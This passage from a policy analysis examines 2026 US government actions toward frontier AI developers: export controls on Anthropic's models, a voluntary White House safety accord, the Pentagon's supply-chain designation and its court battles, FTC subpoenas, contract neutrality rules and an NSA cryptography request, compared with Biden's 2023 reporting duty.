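Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible. The export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. Some of a model's answers could fit that definition, such as detailed help with software for cyberattacks. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any such answers.

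BIS's earlier advice that remote access is not an export also covers cloud software, which weakens Commerce's case. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The November chip rule then left most of the earlier advice in place, which makes the theory behind the June letter look even more like an exception.

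The government's case is strongest for the model weights, which some of Anthropic's foreign employees could handle directly. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which was still law at the time but was not being enforced, would not have applied to Fable's ordinary users.

### Could it happen again?

Commerce could use the same power again at any time, because the statute and the regulation are still in force. In the June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He set no criteria and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models.

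Doubts about the legal theory give a developer limited protection. Willful violations of the Export Control Reform Act carry up to 20 years in prison, so a company will usually comply before challenging a requirement. Congress also exempted most actions under the act from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, so a challenger has to make a more serious claim, such as that Commerce exceeded its authority, as Legion argued. Commerce lifted the requirement a week after Legion sued, leaving little time for a court to test the theory.

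The power covers only foreigners, so a developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans throughout June. The June letter gave AI companies a strong reason to start checking citizenship.

Agencies finished the review framework in August, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they drafted it in private. On September 9, a coalition asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a published list of dangerous cyber tasks could help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and how a developer can object.

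### The accord of September 29

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

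The accord is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" and says the accord leaves room for later legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms less generously as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

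The White House added deadlines on December 3, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026):

- **December 31, 2026:** each company forms an internal safety team and hires an outside auditor.
- **January 31, 2027:** minimum standards for internal controls are due.

The accord imposes no fines for missed deadlines, and its deadlines apply only to companies that signed it. A signatory that breaks its promise could still face legal trouble, because the FTC can treat a false public commitment as deception. The accord brings in auditors a year earlier than Illinois's audit law does, but Illinois can enforce its requirement.

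### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had lost government business before the June letter. It had asked the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

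The government argued that Anthropic might change its software to stop the military from using it in ways the company disliked. A government lawyer told the court it worried that Anthropic would "manipulate the software," according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The military kept using Claude through a system made by the contractor Palantir, which suggests it didn't consider the danger immediate.

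Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed:

- In March, the California court blocked the Pentagon's measures while the case continued.
- In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation under the other law. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of the military during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.
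- In August, the California court found that the designation before it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. It described the government's evidence as "slim."
- On September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

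The majority's reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic, since every developer that runs its own model can change that model. The practical lesson for companies that sell to the military is that they can lose more than a contract by insisting on limits in it.

### Subpoenas, contract terms and a request about cryptography

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission relied on its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it didn't need an AI law. A company can ask the commission to narrow a demand, and the commission must go to court to enforce one that a company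 refuses. The subpoenas don't require changes to any model, but Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and affect how it designs its models.

Federal contracts also impose conditions. In July 2025 Trump turned the AI Action Plan's recommendation on bias into Executive Order 14319. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write those principles into new contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

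A developer can avoid the bias condition by not selling to the government, and a private customer's chatbot is unaffected. Developers that do sell to the government will find it hard to be certain that a model counts as "neutral," because two agencies could disagree about the same answer on climate change or immigration. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, was also considering privacy and security standards for models that handle government data, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*.

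The newest constraint is an NSA request, reported by The New York Times in early December 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their work on cryptography and limit any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks.

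Nobody has reported a legal basis for the NSA's request or a penalty for refusing it. But the NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so both companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure of such discoveries but opposed slowing the research, arguing that other countries and laboratories will make them too.

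### Compared with the reporting duty of 2023

Trump described Biden's executive order as onerous control. The table compares its reporting duty with the measures of Trump's own administration.

| Measure | Legal basis | Notice | Power to stop a release | Right of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | Defense Production Act | Published thresholds, about three months before the first survey | None | No special appeal, but a company could sue |
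| Export letter, June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | About 90 minutes | Yes, in practice | None in the letter, and limited court review |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | None that compels a developer | Classified threshold | None by itself | None |
| September accord | None, a voluntary promise | Public deadlines | None | Not needed |
| Supply-chain designation | Two laws on government purchasing | After contract talks failed | None, but it cuts off federal business | Federal courts |
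| FTC subpoenas | FTC Act | Written demand | None | The commission, then a court |
| "Unbiased AI" condition | Executive order and contract terms | Published before the sale | None | Contract disputes process |
| NSA request | None reported | Private | None, but it concerns research | None |

Biden and Trump both stretched old laws to cover AI. Critics said Congress had never meant the Defense Production Act, which Biden used, for collecting AI safety reports, and the export laws Trump used fit a chatbot at least as badly. Biden's reporting rule let officials read a company's test results but gave them no power to act on them, while Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could use the export laws to shut a product down at short notice.

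The costs also differed in size. Commerce's estimate for the proposed quarterly reports works out to about $67,000 a year for each company. A developer earning a hypothetical $5 million a day from two models would lose $90 million in sales during an 18-day shutdown, more than 1,300 times as much.

### Is deregulation a mirage?

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, argues that the Trump administration is not deregulating AI at all. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, a January editorial in the journal Science (Nelson, 2026), she describes its approach as "hyper-regulation." In her account, the government shapes AI by investing in private companies, controlling immigration, directing research money and trying to override state laws, which leaves more to the discretion of officials and less to procedures the public can follow.

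The events of June fit her argument about discretion better than anything that had happened when she wrote it, but her label is less convincing. A government investment in a chipmaker influences the industry but imposes no duty on a software company. For most businesses that use AI, federal rules have become slightly lighter or stayed the same. The new constraints fall on a handful of frontier developers.

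Those developers mostly complain about unpredictability. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wants a formal process rather than "a one-off license process," according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Other industry representatives said they were reluctant to press the White House for answers because it might respond with export controls. Their reluctance makes the burden harder to measure.

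Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, said in late June that the administration had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" and called its decisions "vibes-based." The moratorium was short. Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic within days of his remarks, and OpenAI had cleared the way for a full launch of GPT-5.6 less than two weeks later. Khan's criticism of the administration's preparation was stronger, because it had not hired the experts it would need to judge such models quickly.

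Despite its objection, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Rozenshtein also wants Congress to write the standards if the federal government is going to block and unblock models.

The administration argues that it is responding to changes in the models and that its principles are the same. In the June 2 order, Trump credited his administration with refusing to stifle innovation, and added that advanced AI also raised national security questions that agencies had to address together. The person who told Axios about the GPT-5.6 request said the government acted because of the model's abilities, not because the administration was suddenly taking a heavier hand. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

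The government has good reason to test a model with new capabilities before millions of people can use it. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, credit the plan with foresight about security but think the White House has since departed from it and added to market uncertainty. National security doesn't explain why Commerce singled out one developer while comparable models stayed on sale, or why it gave that developer 90 minutes. An agency may have to act first in an emergency, but Commerce had five more months to publish a general standard for models. Instead, in November it issued a long rule on chips and remote access to them, and dropped the only published export control on model weights.
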